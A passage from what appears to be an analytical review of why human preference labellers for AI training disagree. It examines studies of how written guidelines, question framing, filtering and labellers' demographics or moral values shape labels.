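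This design splits the organisation's part between guidelines and vendors. Suppose guidelines contribute 0.15 of the 0.2 in the worked example and vendors contribute 0.05. Two labellers who share guidelines but work for different vendors would then correlate at 1.15 / 2.0, or 0.575. Two who share a vendor but have different guidelines would correlate at 1.05 / 2.0, or 0.525. If vendors contributed more than guidelines, the second correlation would be higher than the first.

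The questions about values would help to explain the other differences. If labellers who prize independence keep choosing Response B under either set of guidelines and in both rounds, their values are influencing their choices. If labellers keep differing in ways that their questionnaire answers don't predict, the cause is more likely to be taste, knowledge or their own interpretation of the guidelines, although the questionnaire may have missed the relevant value. If differences between vendors disappear among labellers with similar values, the vendors probably differ in whom they hire rather than in how they manage them.

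Quality checks could spoil the comparison. If one set of guidelines is harder to follow, more people in that group will fail the vendor's tests, and those who pass will no longer be comparable across the two groups. The researcher would have to keep the labels of everyone she assigned, including those who fail. She would also have to give each group its own chat room, so that rulings meant for one group didn't reach the other.

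Even a clean result would apply only to guidelines and items like those in the experiment. Two sets of guidelines that differ in a few words will have little effect on the labels, while a rule to choose the longer response would determine almost every label. The researcher should therefore use guidelines that developers have used and items sampled from real training data. Four vendors would provide four separate tests of the guidelines but only a rough idea of how much vendors vary.

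### The nearest published studies

No known published study combines these features. The closest one on preference labels is *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), which used MultiPref, one of the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons. In 2,885 of them, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two pairs gave different labels in 23.6% of those cases and chose opposite winners in 9.2%.

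Jha attributes these figures to whom a project hires, but chance could produce much of the difference. Suppose crowdworkers and experts had identical views and split 82 to 18 on every item, with no ties. Two random pairs of labellers would still choose opposite winners on about 9% of the items where each pair was unanimous. Shuffling the four labellers on each item into two random pairs and counting how often the pairs differed would give a fairer baseline. Jha doesn't report one, but he does report that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so much of the variation is within a pool.

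The choice of pool did not change the ranking of the six models that wrote the responses. Differences on particular items can cancel out when averaged over thousands of items. A reward model learns from individual labels, so these differences may still affect it.

Unlike Jha, Chew and colleagues had repeated judgments, but from a single project. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other in each of 500 pairs, and explained their answers. Two months later, in a blinded review, the same four people judged whether the collected labels and explanations made sense.

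The results depended on what Chew and colleagues counted as an error. When they counted every departure from the consensus, the variance was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between annotators. When they counted only labels that the annotator herself later rejected, the variance was close to zero between items and 1.41 between annotators. The four annotators are too few for a good estimate of how annotators vary. Neither analysis has a separate term for an annotator's lasting view of a particular item, which is where her values would appear.

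Researchers rarely repeat a whole labelling project, whatever the subject. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, knew of only a few earlier experiments that had tested repeatability. They analysed nine tasks, labelling material such as tweets, product reviews and videos, that researchers had run more than once, sometimes with differently qualified labellers. None of the tasks involved choosing between two responses from a language model.

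## What happens to labels when the instructions change

Researchers have randomly assigned people labelling hate speech to different guidelines, but no known study has done this with preference labellers. People's moral and political views affect what they call hateful, so labelling hate speech is a fair test of whether written rules can override a labeller's own opinion.

### Three sets of instructions for the same 200 posts

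Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions. Under descriptive instructions, labellers give their own view, and under prescriptive instructions they apply a stated standard whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive instructions, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators choose neither, and so collect labels that mix personal beliefs with half-stated rules.

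In one experiment, 60 people in the UK judged whether each of the same 200 Twitter posts was hateful. They were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned to three sets of instructions, 20 people to each.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
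| Detailed guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Ignore personal feelings and apply the linked guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | The same question about criteria | Hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given the detailed guidelines agreed with each other much more often than people asked for their own opinion, but people given only the short definition did not. The posts that divided the own-opinion group also tended to divide the short-definition group. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, although an ambiguous post could divide both groups regardless of those views.

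The detail in the guidelines may not explain the whole gain in agreement. Only the guidelines group read that the researchers wanted objective judgments and that labellers should disregard their own feelings. Some of the gain could come from knowing whose judgment to give, which Coyne thinks companies often leave unclear. A fourth group, given the short definition and the same request to disregard feelings, would have tested this.

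One can calculate how often a group's members used each answer from their percentage agreement and kappa. One answer makes up about 80% of the labels in the own-view and short-definition groups and about 83% in the guidelines group. If it was the same answer in all three groups, the guidelines hardly changed how often people called a post hateful, and mainly changed whether they called the same posts hateful.

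The researchers designed the experiment to produce disagreement. They used only posts on which three earlier labellers had split two to one, and they put ten men and ten women in each group because they expected the sexes to disagree. People often agree on clear cases even when they have hardly any guidelines, so detailed rules would make less difference in an ordinary dataset.

The experiment compares agreement within groups that had different instructions and shows that guidelines can remove most of the disagreement within a group. But nobody labelled a post twice, so the guidelines may have overridden lasting opinions about hate speech or given an answer to people who would otherwise have guessed. Both would raise kappa, so the result doesn't show how much of the disagreement in the own-view group came from values.

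A kappa of 0.78 does not show that the guidelines were right, because people who follow the same bad rule also agree. It is also harder to write rules for preference labels. Guidelines can list what makes a post hate speech, but a labeller comparing two chatbot responses usually has to weigh several good and bad qualities against one another.

### Questions of fact and questions about a rule

The form of a question can change the labels even when the rule behind it stays the same. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label an object differently when asked a factual question about it than when asked whether it breaks a rule based on those facts. Suppose a school bans skirts above the knee. Labellers asked whether a skirt in a photograph ends above the knee may answer differently from those asked whether it violates the dress code,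 even though the first answer logically determines the second.

Asking labellers to describe the facts can lead to different results from asking them to judge whether a rule was violated. The philanthropic organisation Community Jameel reports in *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?* that models that judged dress-code violations from factual descriptions found more violations than models trained on people's judgments about violations. A likely reason is that people who judge a violation make allowances the written rule doesn't mention. Balagopalan and colleagues report that this choice of question can affect a model's performance more than the size of its dataset does.

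In the example of the father's car keys, a developer with a rule against making personal decisions for users could ask labellers whether a response tells the daughter what to do, or whether it breaks the rule. Response A plainly tells her what to do. But some labellers who agree that it does would still say the response doesn't break the rule, because the father is a danger to other people. A developer that turns its guidelines into a checklist of facts and adds up the answers may therefore apply a stricter standard than its own staff would.

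Instructions can also produce patterns that look like the labellers' own habits. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) traced biases in language-understanding test datasets to the dataset creators' instructions. Researchers had often blamed crowdworkers for such biases. A bias from the instructions affects everyone on a project, so agreement within the project can't reveal it.

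### The same label for different reasons

People can agree closely on labels while reading the guidelines differently. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, tested this with 200 sentences from English news articles. The task was to classify each sentence as subjective or objective using 12 written criteria. Two people recorded only the label, as is usual. Another two recorded which criteria applied, without knowing which label each criterion led to, and the researchers then derived the labels.

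The pair who recorded criteria chose different ones for 115 of the 200 sentences but still gave 66 of those the same label. Their labels also matched on the 85 sentences where they chose identical criteria. They therefore agreed on the labels for 151 sentences, but used different criteria for 44% of these. A researcher who saw only the labels would have counted all 151 as successful applications of the guidelines.

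In 58 of the 66 cases, the two people had no criterion in common, which is a real difference in how they applied the rules. The difference was minor in the other eight, where one person had chosen everything the other had and added something more. Matching exactly is also much harder with 12 criteria to choose from than with two labels. Krippendorff's alpha for the choice of criteria was 0.29 on the first hundred sentences and 0.39 on the second, against 0.46 and 0.58 for the resulting labels.

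The pair who recorded only labels said that they relied less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the study went on. They looked up the rules mainly for difficult sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that the pair may still have been following the guidelines, having learned them by heart. Their agreement also rose, from an alpha of 0.54 to 0.62. Two people are too few to generalise from, but if labellers on long projects also stop consulting the guidelines, later changes may take a while to affect their labels.

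Recording the criteria took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with 60 for the labels alone. Recording them for preference labels would let a developer tell whether two labellers disagree over which rule takes priority or read the same rule differently.

### Revising guidelines, discussing cases and filtering labels

Most projects draft one set of guidelines, try it out, and revise it if labellers disagree too often, rather than comparing different sets. The manual *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) describes this as a cycle that continues until agreement is satisfactory. It calls a kappa of 0.6 acceptable but generally recommends at least 0.8, and says two rounds are usually enough.

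This procedure favours rules that are easy to apply. For the car-keys question, labellers could easily agree on which response recommends a professional assessment, but they would agree less often on which one better balances an old man's independence against other people's safety. A developer that kept revising until kappa reached 0.8 would probably end up with the first rule, even if the second better describes what it wants.

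Reported gains from revising instructions also tend to reflect other changes made at the same time. For *CEHA* (2024), a dataset about conflict in the Horn of Africa, annotators decided whether a text described a relevant event. After a first trial, the researchers clarified ambiguous cases, added examples and held feedback sessions, and average kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.63. But the 0.63 comes from only 20 examples and is averaged over four annotators, after the researchers removed another for low agreement with the rest. If that person's labels counted towards the 0.31, some of the improvement came from the removal.

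*LoCar* (2026) had annotators judge the output of in-car AI assistants on several measures and give written reasons. After follow-up interviews, the researchers attributed 696 disagreements among 1,908 cases mainly to ambiguous definitions of the measures, not to the difficulty of the cases. They then clarified the guidelines, asked for fuller reasons and ran a second round on 1,200 cases, which they say reduced the differences in interpretation.

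If that diagnosis is right, more than a third of the cases divided people who were trying to apply the same written criteria to an AI system. The interviews are a strength, because most lists of causes come from researchers' own reading of the items. But people don't always know why they chose a label, and if an interviewer asks about the definitions, they may well say the definitions were unclear. The paper's numbers are also puzzling, because it mentions three annotators for each case but only 2,412 individual annotations across both rounds, fewer than the 3,108 cases.

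The labelling guidelines for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* listed six qualities of a good summary in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. The guidelines also said that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality off against another, and that labellers would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

Labellers therefore learned much of the standard from sources other than the written document. During paid training, they labelled a shared set of comparisons, and after some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, 10 to 20% of their comparisons came from a shared pool, and the researchers showed labellers cases where they had disagreed with colleagues. Labellers could also discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls. Another company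 that copied only the written guidelines might get quite different labels.

The researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that discussion can remove much of the disagreement. Lasting differences in values should be harder to resolve this way than a missed detail or an unclear criterion. But the researchers all worked on the same project, and a summary of a Reddit post rarely raises a moral question. Some may also have deferred to a colleague without changing their minds.

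The researchers worried that labellers' criteria would gradually shift, so most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one fixed model. Labellers preferred the human-written ones at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that their criteria held steady on average, but the check would not detect a change in how they judged other kinds of summaries.

Leaving out labels from workers who agreed less often with the researchers didn't improve the reward model, and discarding labels that workers gave with low confidence made it worse. Combining three labels by majority vote slightly raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%.

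Nvidia's team took the opposite approach for *HelpSteer2* (2024), one of the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement. Up to five people scored each response, and the team kept only the three closest scores. The team's vendor also reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed the work of annotators whom it didn't trust or who often disagreed with others. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Together, the vendor and the team excluded about half of all annotations.

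Selecting the closest three scores raises kappa even if nobody's judgment improves. If labellers choose between two answers, at least three of any five labels will match, so this method would produce perfect agreement even if they chose at random. HelpSteer2's longer scale reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The gain in kappa is therefore poor evidence that labellers came to share a standard.

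*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of how dataset creators check their work, recommends improving the guidelines before filtering any data. It warns that filtering can make the data less diverse, and advises researchers to find out first why people disagreed. However, changing the guidelines may force a project to review or discard the labels it already has.

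### Judges, labellers and the room that rules leave

Even very long guidelines have gaps. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021, according to a leak that Röttger and colleagues cite, and detailed legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study this freedom to interpret, which they call discretion. They compare labellers to judges, who also have discretion that legislatures sometimes limit with sentencing guidelines.

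Legal philosophers have long disagreed about what judges do when the rules don't settle a case. H. L. A. Hart argued that no set of rules can anticipate everything, so judges sometimes have to make a choice that the law leaves open. Ronald Dworkin replied that judges are still bound by principles. He thought that a rule either applies or doesn't, but a principle has a "dimension of weight", so a judge has to decide how much each one counts in the case. If two labellers fill a gap in their guidelines differently, both may be within their rights on Hart's account, while on Dworkin's one of them may have weighed the principles badly, even though neither broke a rule.

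Buyl and colleagues also stress the differences between legal precedents and preference labels. Precedents build up slowly, and courts can review and correct them. A preference label records a choice without the reason for it, and a developer can train a model on thousands of such choices and release it to millions of users.

To measure discretion, they start with a list of principles and ask, for each item, which response each principle favours. There are three possible outcomes. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if they favour different responses, and they are indifferent if none has a preference. Only consensus leaves the labeller no discretion. Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the consensus arbitrary:

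arbitrariness = choices against the consensus / all choices on items with a consensus

For conflicts, they calculate what they call the supremacy of one principle over another:

supremacy of c over d = conflicts in which the labeller sides with c / all conflicts between c and d

Both measures leave out items on which the labeller has no preference. Each principle then receives a weight w, chosen so that the weights predict the supremacies as well as possible:

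supremacy of c over d ≈ logistic(w_c − w_d)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with principles in place of responses. To compare two labellers, or a labeller and a model, Buyl and colleagues rank the principles by weight for each and calculate roughly what share of pairs of principles appear in opposite order in the two rankings. They call the result the discretion discrepancy, which is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones.

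### A question about atheism

In an item from Anthropic's harmlessness data, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One response suggests thinking about how belief in God can be good for the friend. The other asks how the user wants to persuade them. The principles "Balance both sides" and "Avoid harm" favour the first response, while "Be helpful" and "Be obedient" favour the second. The dataset records the first as the human choice.

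This counts as a win for "Balance both sides" over "Be helpful". If labellers sided with balance in 70 of 100 such conflicts, its supremacy over helpfulness would be 0.70, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the two weights. The item also counts as a win for "Balance both sides" over "Be obedient", and for "Avoid harm" over both "Be helpful" and "Be obedient".

The verdict depends on how one reads the principles. The full wording of "Balance both sides" is about controversial political issues, which may not cover a conversation between friends about religion. The principle about harm may not apply either, since it is hard to see how either response could harm anyone. If neither principle applied, the remaining two would agree on the second response, and the same human choice would count as arbitrary rather than as a legitimate use of discretion.

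### GPT-4o as the judge of principles

Buyl and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to interpret 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draw up principles with public input. They asked it which of two responses was better under each principle, and it could answer that neither was. They applied the method to 2,354 items from Anthropic's harmlessness data (hh-rlhf) and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University.

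The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of items and were in consensus or indifferent on the rest. The table shows how often people and models chose against a consensus.

| Who chose | Anthropic's data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Two reward models trained on human labels | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
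| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The evidence is too weak to support Buyl and colleagues' conclusion that labellers often use their power arbitrarily, or their comparison of current practice to a "kangaroo court". The labellers had never seen the 21 principles, and Buyl and colleagues used GPT-4o to determine what each principle required. GPT-4o's own near-perfect score shows only that its judgements are consistent with each other, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Human labellers departed from GPT-4o's consensus 28.9% of the time, so they matched it about 71% of the time, close to the rate at which InstructGPT's labellers matched one another.

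The definition of consensus further weakens the charge. Each principle, taken alone, favoured neither response on most items, and one principle that favours a response is enough for a consensus if no other opposes it. Suppose GPT-4o rates one response as sounding slightly more like a person with an identity of its own, and no other principle applies. A labeller who picks that response because it is kinder then counts as having made an arbitrary choice.

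The reward models give another reason to doubt that choices against the consensus were mostly random slips. Training on tens of thousands of labels should have averaged out many such slips, yet the models trained on Anthropic's data still went against the consensus about 22% of the time. Some of this must be the models' own errors, since they predicted only about 75% of human choices correctly. The rest would be a pattern that many labels share, which is more likely to reflect a common standard than arbitrary choice.

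The more basic point, that reasonable principles will often conflict, still holds. Readers can check this in the published examples without trusting GPT-4o. The exact share of conflicts is less certain because it depends on both the list of principles and the model. Buyl and colleagues could test the model's readings by asking several people to judge a sample of items one principle at a time. If those people disagreed, even a single principle would leave room for discretion.

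Rankings of principles reflect the instructions labellers were given. In Anthropic's data, labels most often agreed with the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful and being obedient ranked near the bottom. But the company had asked the crowdworkers to choose the more harmful response, not to judge helpfulness, so the low ranking of helpfulness is weak evidence of how much they value it.

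PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety, and each set of labels implies a ranking of principles. The helpfulness ranking ordered about 26% of pairs of principles differently from the overall ranking, and the safety ranking ordered 32% differently. The same model was used to read the principles in every case, so a change of model doesn't explain these differences. This is a modest but direct sign that preference labels depend on the question asked.

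A comparison between the two datasets also fits the view that guidelines matter. Peking University's labellers checked responses against 19 categories of harm and had to rank a response that was safe in every category above one that was unsafe in any. Their safety labels went against the consensus 14.0% of the time, about half the rate for Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had much more freedom. However, the datasets contain different prompts and responses, and GPT-4o may have found one dataset easier to judge.

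Neither comparison shows how individual labellers used their discretion, because Buyl and colleagues treated all the labels in a dataset as one person's choices. A supremacy of 0.70 could therefore mean either that labellers consistently disagree with one another or that they all waver, and only repeated labels could show which. If a developer also asked labellers which principle decided each choice, as Ruggeri and colleagues asked theirs to name a criterion, it would no longer need GPT-4o to guess the principle.

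## How far a labeller's background and moral views predict the labels

If labellers disagree because their values differ, anyone who knows a labeller's values should be able to predict some of her labels. A developer who knew that she cares a lot about old people's independence could guess that she would favour letting the father keep his car keys for now. Researchers have tried to predict labels from people's demographic groups, from the moral and political views they report, and from summaries of their earlier labels.

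Most of these studies use ratings of single texts, such as how toxic a comment is, and in most of them people gave their own opinion. Personal values can influence such ratings more than they could if people were following a company's guidelines. The studies also compare people who worked on the same project, so their results are about disagreement within a group.

### Differences between groups

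*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Participants read short definitions of five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness, and marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that a response had each quality.

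Men were less likely than women to call a response toxic or to see gender stereotypes in it. Conservatives rated responses higher than liberals did for sensitivity and emotional awareness, and Black participants rated them higher than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found the responses less helpful than people under 31 did. Seven of the 70 comparisons with the reference groups were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce three or four. Several of the seven were strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

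Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a reduction in the odds (an odds ratio of 0.82), which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The difference in probability is smaller. If a woman has a 40% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, a comparable man has a chance of about 35%.

People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and across groups it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. If gender or politics caused most of the disagreement, people who shared a gender or political outlook should have agreed much more closely.

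Li and colleagues also found that men gave lower ratings than women when 100 Americans used their own values to rate how harmful the PluriHarms prompts were. Liberals and more educated people also gave lower ratings, while people who often used social media or had experienced abuse online gave higher ones. The gender difference appeared in two studies with different tasks. The political difference was less consistent, since Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between liberals and conservatives on toxicity.

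*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that group differences tend to be largest when a text is about the group in question. For instance, LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other annotators do. Ali and colleagues found a modest gap between men and women even though all their prompts were about gender, so the gap might be smaller on more ordinary prompts.

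The best-known datasets that record labellers' backgrounds differ in how well they suit comparisons between groups. PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, as Chua and colleagues note, but they chose their own subjects and so rated different responses. If Brazilians gave higher scores than Germans, they might have higher opinions of chatbots or might have asked easier questions. DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of conversations with AI, avoids this problem because its 104 raters all judged the same 350 conversations, using a rubric for different kinds of harm.

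### Why group averages predict individuals badly

Suppose that on the car-keys question, 60 of 100 labellers over 70 choose Response B, which leaves the decision to the family, but only 45 of 100 younger labellers do. The gap of 15 percentage points would be statistically significant, and a newspaper could fairly report that older people care more about a father's independence.

Age would still be a poor guide to any one labeller's choice. Guessing B for everybody would be right 52.5% of the time, and guessing B for the older labellers and A for the younger ones would be right 57.5% of the time. Two labellers over 70 would disagree about 48% of the time, and an older and a younger labeller about 51%. Age would explain only 2.3% of the variance in the choices.

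The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information improves predictions about individuals. They used 5,002 Americans' toxicity labels for 22,360 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, collected in a project that encouraged subjective answers.

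The researchers' basic model learned to predict each person's labels from other labels that person had given. They then added a component that all people of the same gender shared, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people randomly among the groups. The table shows the results for gender, on a measure of accuracy that weighs toxic and non-toxic comments equally, with a maximum of 100.

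| Whose labels | No group information | Real gender | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The differences were not statistically significant for gender or any of the other three attributes. But the model had an average of about 22 labels per person for training and testing, and these may already have contained any information that a labeller's gender could add. The result therefore doesn't rule out that demographics help predict the choices of a labeller with no earlier labels.

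In the 2025 study, Orlikowski and colleagues tested that case by training Llama 3, Meta's language model, on five datasets with 2,614 annotators in total. The tasks were to rate the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, and the safety of the DICES conversations. With each text, the model received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an identity number, or both, or neither.

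When the model predicted how annotators in its training data would label new texts, demographic information helped a little and each annotator's identity number helped much more. Adding demographics to the identity number did not substantially improve the predictions further. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographics helped almost not at all.

Most of the small gain for familiar annotators came from people with a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those attributes identify her, and the model could learn her labelling habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. But the model was given only four attributes, which did not include politics or religion.

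Group differences that barely help predict one person's labels can still matter to a developer, because training averages over thousands of labels. Ali and colleagues trained seven language models separately on ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's.

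GPT-4o-mini, a language model, gave these scores, and its verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. If it rates emotional awareness more as liberal or White participants do, it would favour the models trained on their ratings. The experiment still shows that the choice of labellers can change a model's behaviour, at least as measured by one AI judge, even though group membership predicts little about any one labeller.

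### How much personal information explains

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in labels is associated with information about the labellers. They analysed ten existing datasets and, for comparison, presidential votes in a US election survey. The table shows a selection of their results. "Basic" information means demographics such as age and gender. The last two columns follow from the figures they report.

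| What people judged | Information about them | Explained by that information | Explained by the text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of posts on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | Basic, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Social acceptability, mostly US crowdworkers | Basic | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Toxicity of tweets | Basic, attitudes | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Basic | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
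| Politeness of emails | Basic | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers in 87 countries | Basic | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Their own vote for president | Basic, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

The offensiveness and politeness ratings come from POPQUORN, a dataset built to study how demographics affect labels. Even there, demographics explained less than 3% of the variance.

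Background predicts political choices much better. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that Chua and colleagues cite, 73% of Malays wanted to keep the special privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples), while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment for all races and religions. People often vote with their group, and this question was directly about what each group stood to gain or lose, unlike the question of whether an email is polite.

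Hu and Collier also gave language models a description of each labeller and asked them to predict that labeller's ratings. The descriptions improved the predictions only slightly, and in some cases made them worse. On survey questions, where personal information explains more, one model with 70 billion parameters captured up to 81% of the variance that a statistical regression could explain. The models could therefore use information about people when it was relevant, but it was barely relevant in most of the labelling datasets.

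The regression measured only whether some people give higher or lower ratings across all texts, so the low percentages do not show that values hardly matter. Suppose conservatives rate jokes about religion one point more offensive than liberals do, and jokes about immigrants one point less offensive. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both, the two groups have the same average, and political outlook explains none of the variance. Yet a difference in values should produce just this kind of pattern. Such differences cannot cancel out in the vote for president, because it is a single question, so the comparison with labelling is less fair than it looks.

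Some of the unexplained variance also comes from labellers' inconsistency. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers often changed their own labels for offensive language, so even a complete account of a worker's background and values could not predict those labels perfectly.

### Moral and political views

Hu and Collier's datasets offer little evidence that a labeller's stated views predict her judgments better than her age or gender, even though those views are closer to her values. In the three datasets that recorded attitudes, including the toxicity ratings of tweets that Sap and other researchers published in 2022, personal information explained 3.6% to 10.6% of the variance. In the seven with only demographics, it explained 0.5% to 9.7%. But the datasets differ in their tasks and in whom they recruited, so comparing predictions with and without attitudes in the same dataset would be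 a fairer test. Orlikowski and colleagues mention one study in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics, but its models had only 600 training examples.

Li and colleagues measured moral outlook more thoroughly. Their 100 participants filled in a short form of the Schwartz Value Survey, which covers the values that guide people's lives. They also answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to concerns such as harm, fairness, authority and purity. Other questions covered empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI. The researchers condensed the answers into three factors, one of which contrasted concern for power and authority with concern for other people's welfare.

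These factors and ten demographic traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings. The figure rose to 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits, such as education with empathy. The content of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues argue that traits could never have explained much of the total, because most of the variation lies between prompts, and that the contribution of traits is small but systematic.

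Even these figures may be too high. Thirteen traits assigned at random to 100 people would, on average, explain about 13% of the variance in those people's average ratings. If differences between people made up 15% of the total variance, random traits would explain about 2% of the total. Combinations of traits offer many more chances of an accidental fit. The model also had a term for each prompt but none for each person, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about their traits, which makes weak relationships look more certain than they are. Testing the model on a new group of 100 people would show how much of the result replicates.

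Li and colleagues also found that some traits changed which harms people reacted to. People who leaned towards power and authority gave more weight to sexual content and less to child harm and fairness. Such differences are better evidence that values affect labels than a general tendency to rate high or low would be. The effects were small, though, with coefficients of about 0.03. Because each factor combines several questionnaires, the results don't show how much any single moral foundation contributed.

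### Values inferred from earlier labels

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen et al., 2025) describes another way to predict a labeller's ratings. A language model reads a sample of a person's ratings and writes a description of the values they seem to express, called a value profile. A second model uses the profile to predict that person's other ratings. The profiles contained more useful information about people than their demographics did, and kept at least 70% of the useful information in the sampled ratings. Grouping people by similar profiles also explained more of their ratings than grouping them by the most predictive demographic traits.

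Li and colleagues tried the method on PluriHarms. They used 100 of each person's ratings as examples and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to predict the other 50. The table gives the average error on the 100-point scale.

| What GPT-4.1 knew | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 26.3 points |
| The average ratings of all participants on 100 prompts | 25.4 points |
| A value profile of the person | 23.3 points |
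| The person's own ratings of the 100 prompts | 19.6 points |

A person's own ratings reduced the error by about a quarter, and the profile reduced it by just under half as much. Li and colleagues suggest that written profiles don't fully capture what drives people's judgments.

These results count against the idea that labels express only passing impulses, because a person's earlier ratings would not predict such impulses. Something about each labeller must last from one prompt to the next, but it need not be a value. Some people use the top of a scale more freely than others, and a model could improve its predictions a good deal just by learning that a person rates everything 15 points above average. The identity numbers in the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues could have helped in the same way. A baseline that used only each person's average rating would show how much of the gain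 comes from this habit.

A value profile written by a language model may not describe the labeller's values. If she gives low harm ratings, the model may write that she believes in free access to information, when she may only have been reluctant to use the top of the scale. Researchers could check the profiles against people's own accounts of their values. PluriHarms would suit this because it contains both ratings and questionnaires.

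A profile could also reflect the employer's values. Suppose a company's guidelines forbid making personal decisions for users, and a labeller follows them. Her profile, and those of all her colleagues, might then include respect for families' right to decide for themselves. To check whether this value is her own or the company's, a researcher could infer her profile from labels she made under one set of guidelines and test how well it predicts her labels under another.

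### From opinion ratings to commercial preference labels

All the effect sizes above come from ratings of single texts. Many of the published differences between groups may disappear when labellers compare responses, because general harshness or leniency cancels out. If conservatives see slightly more emotional awareness than liberals in every response, the two groups will still prefer the same one. The remaining differences would be those that depend on content, such as a stronger reaction to sexual material, and researchers have measured these least.

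A labeller's values can also affect her label only if the two responses differ in a way that matters to those values. Ali and colleagues cite a Community Alignment study of 15,000 people in five countries, in which the preferences of 21 leading language models varied much less than people's. If both responses suggest a driving assessment for a user's father, a labeller who thinks the family should take away his keys today can't show it. Her label will reflect something else, perhaps which response is shorter. Values might predict labels better if developers offered labellers more varied responses.

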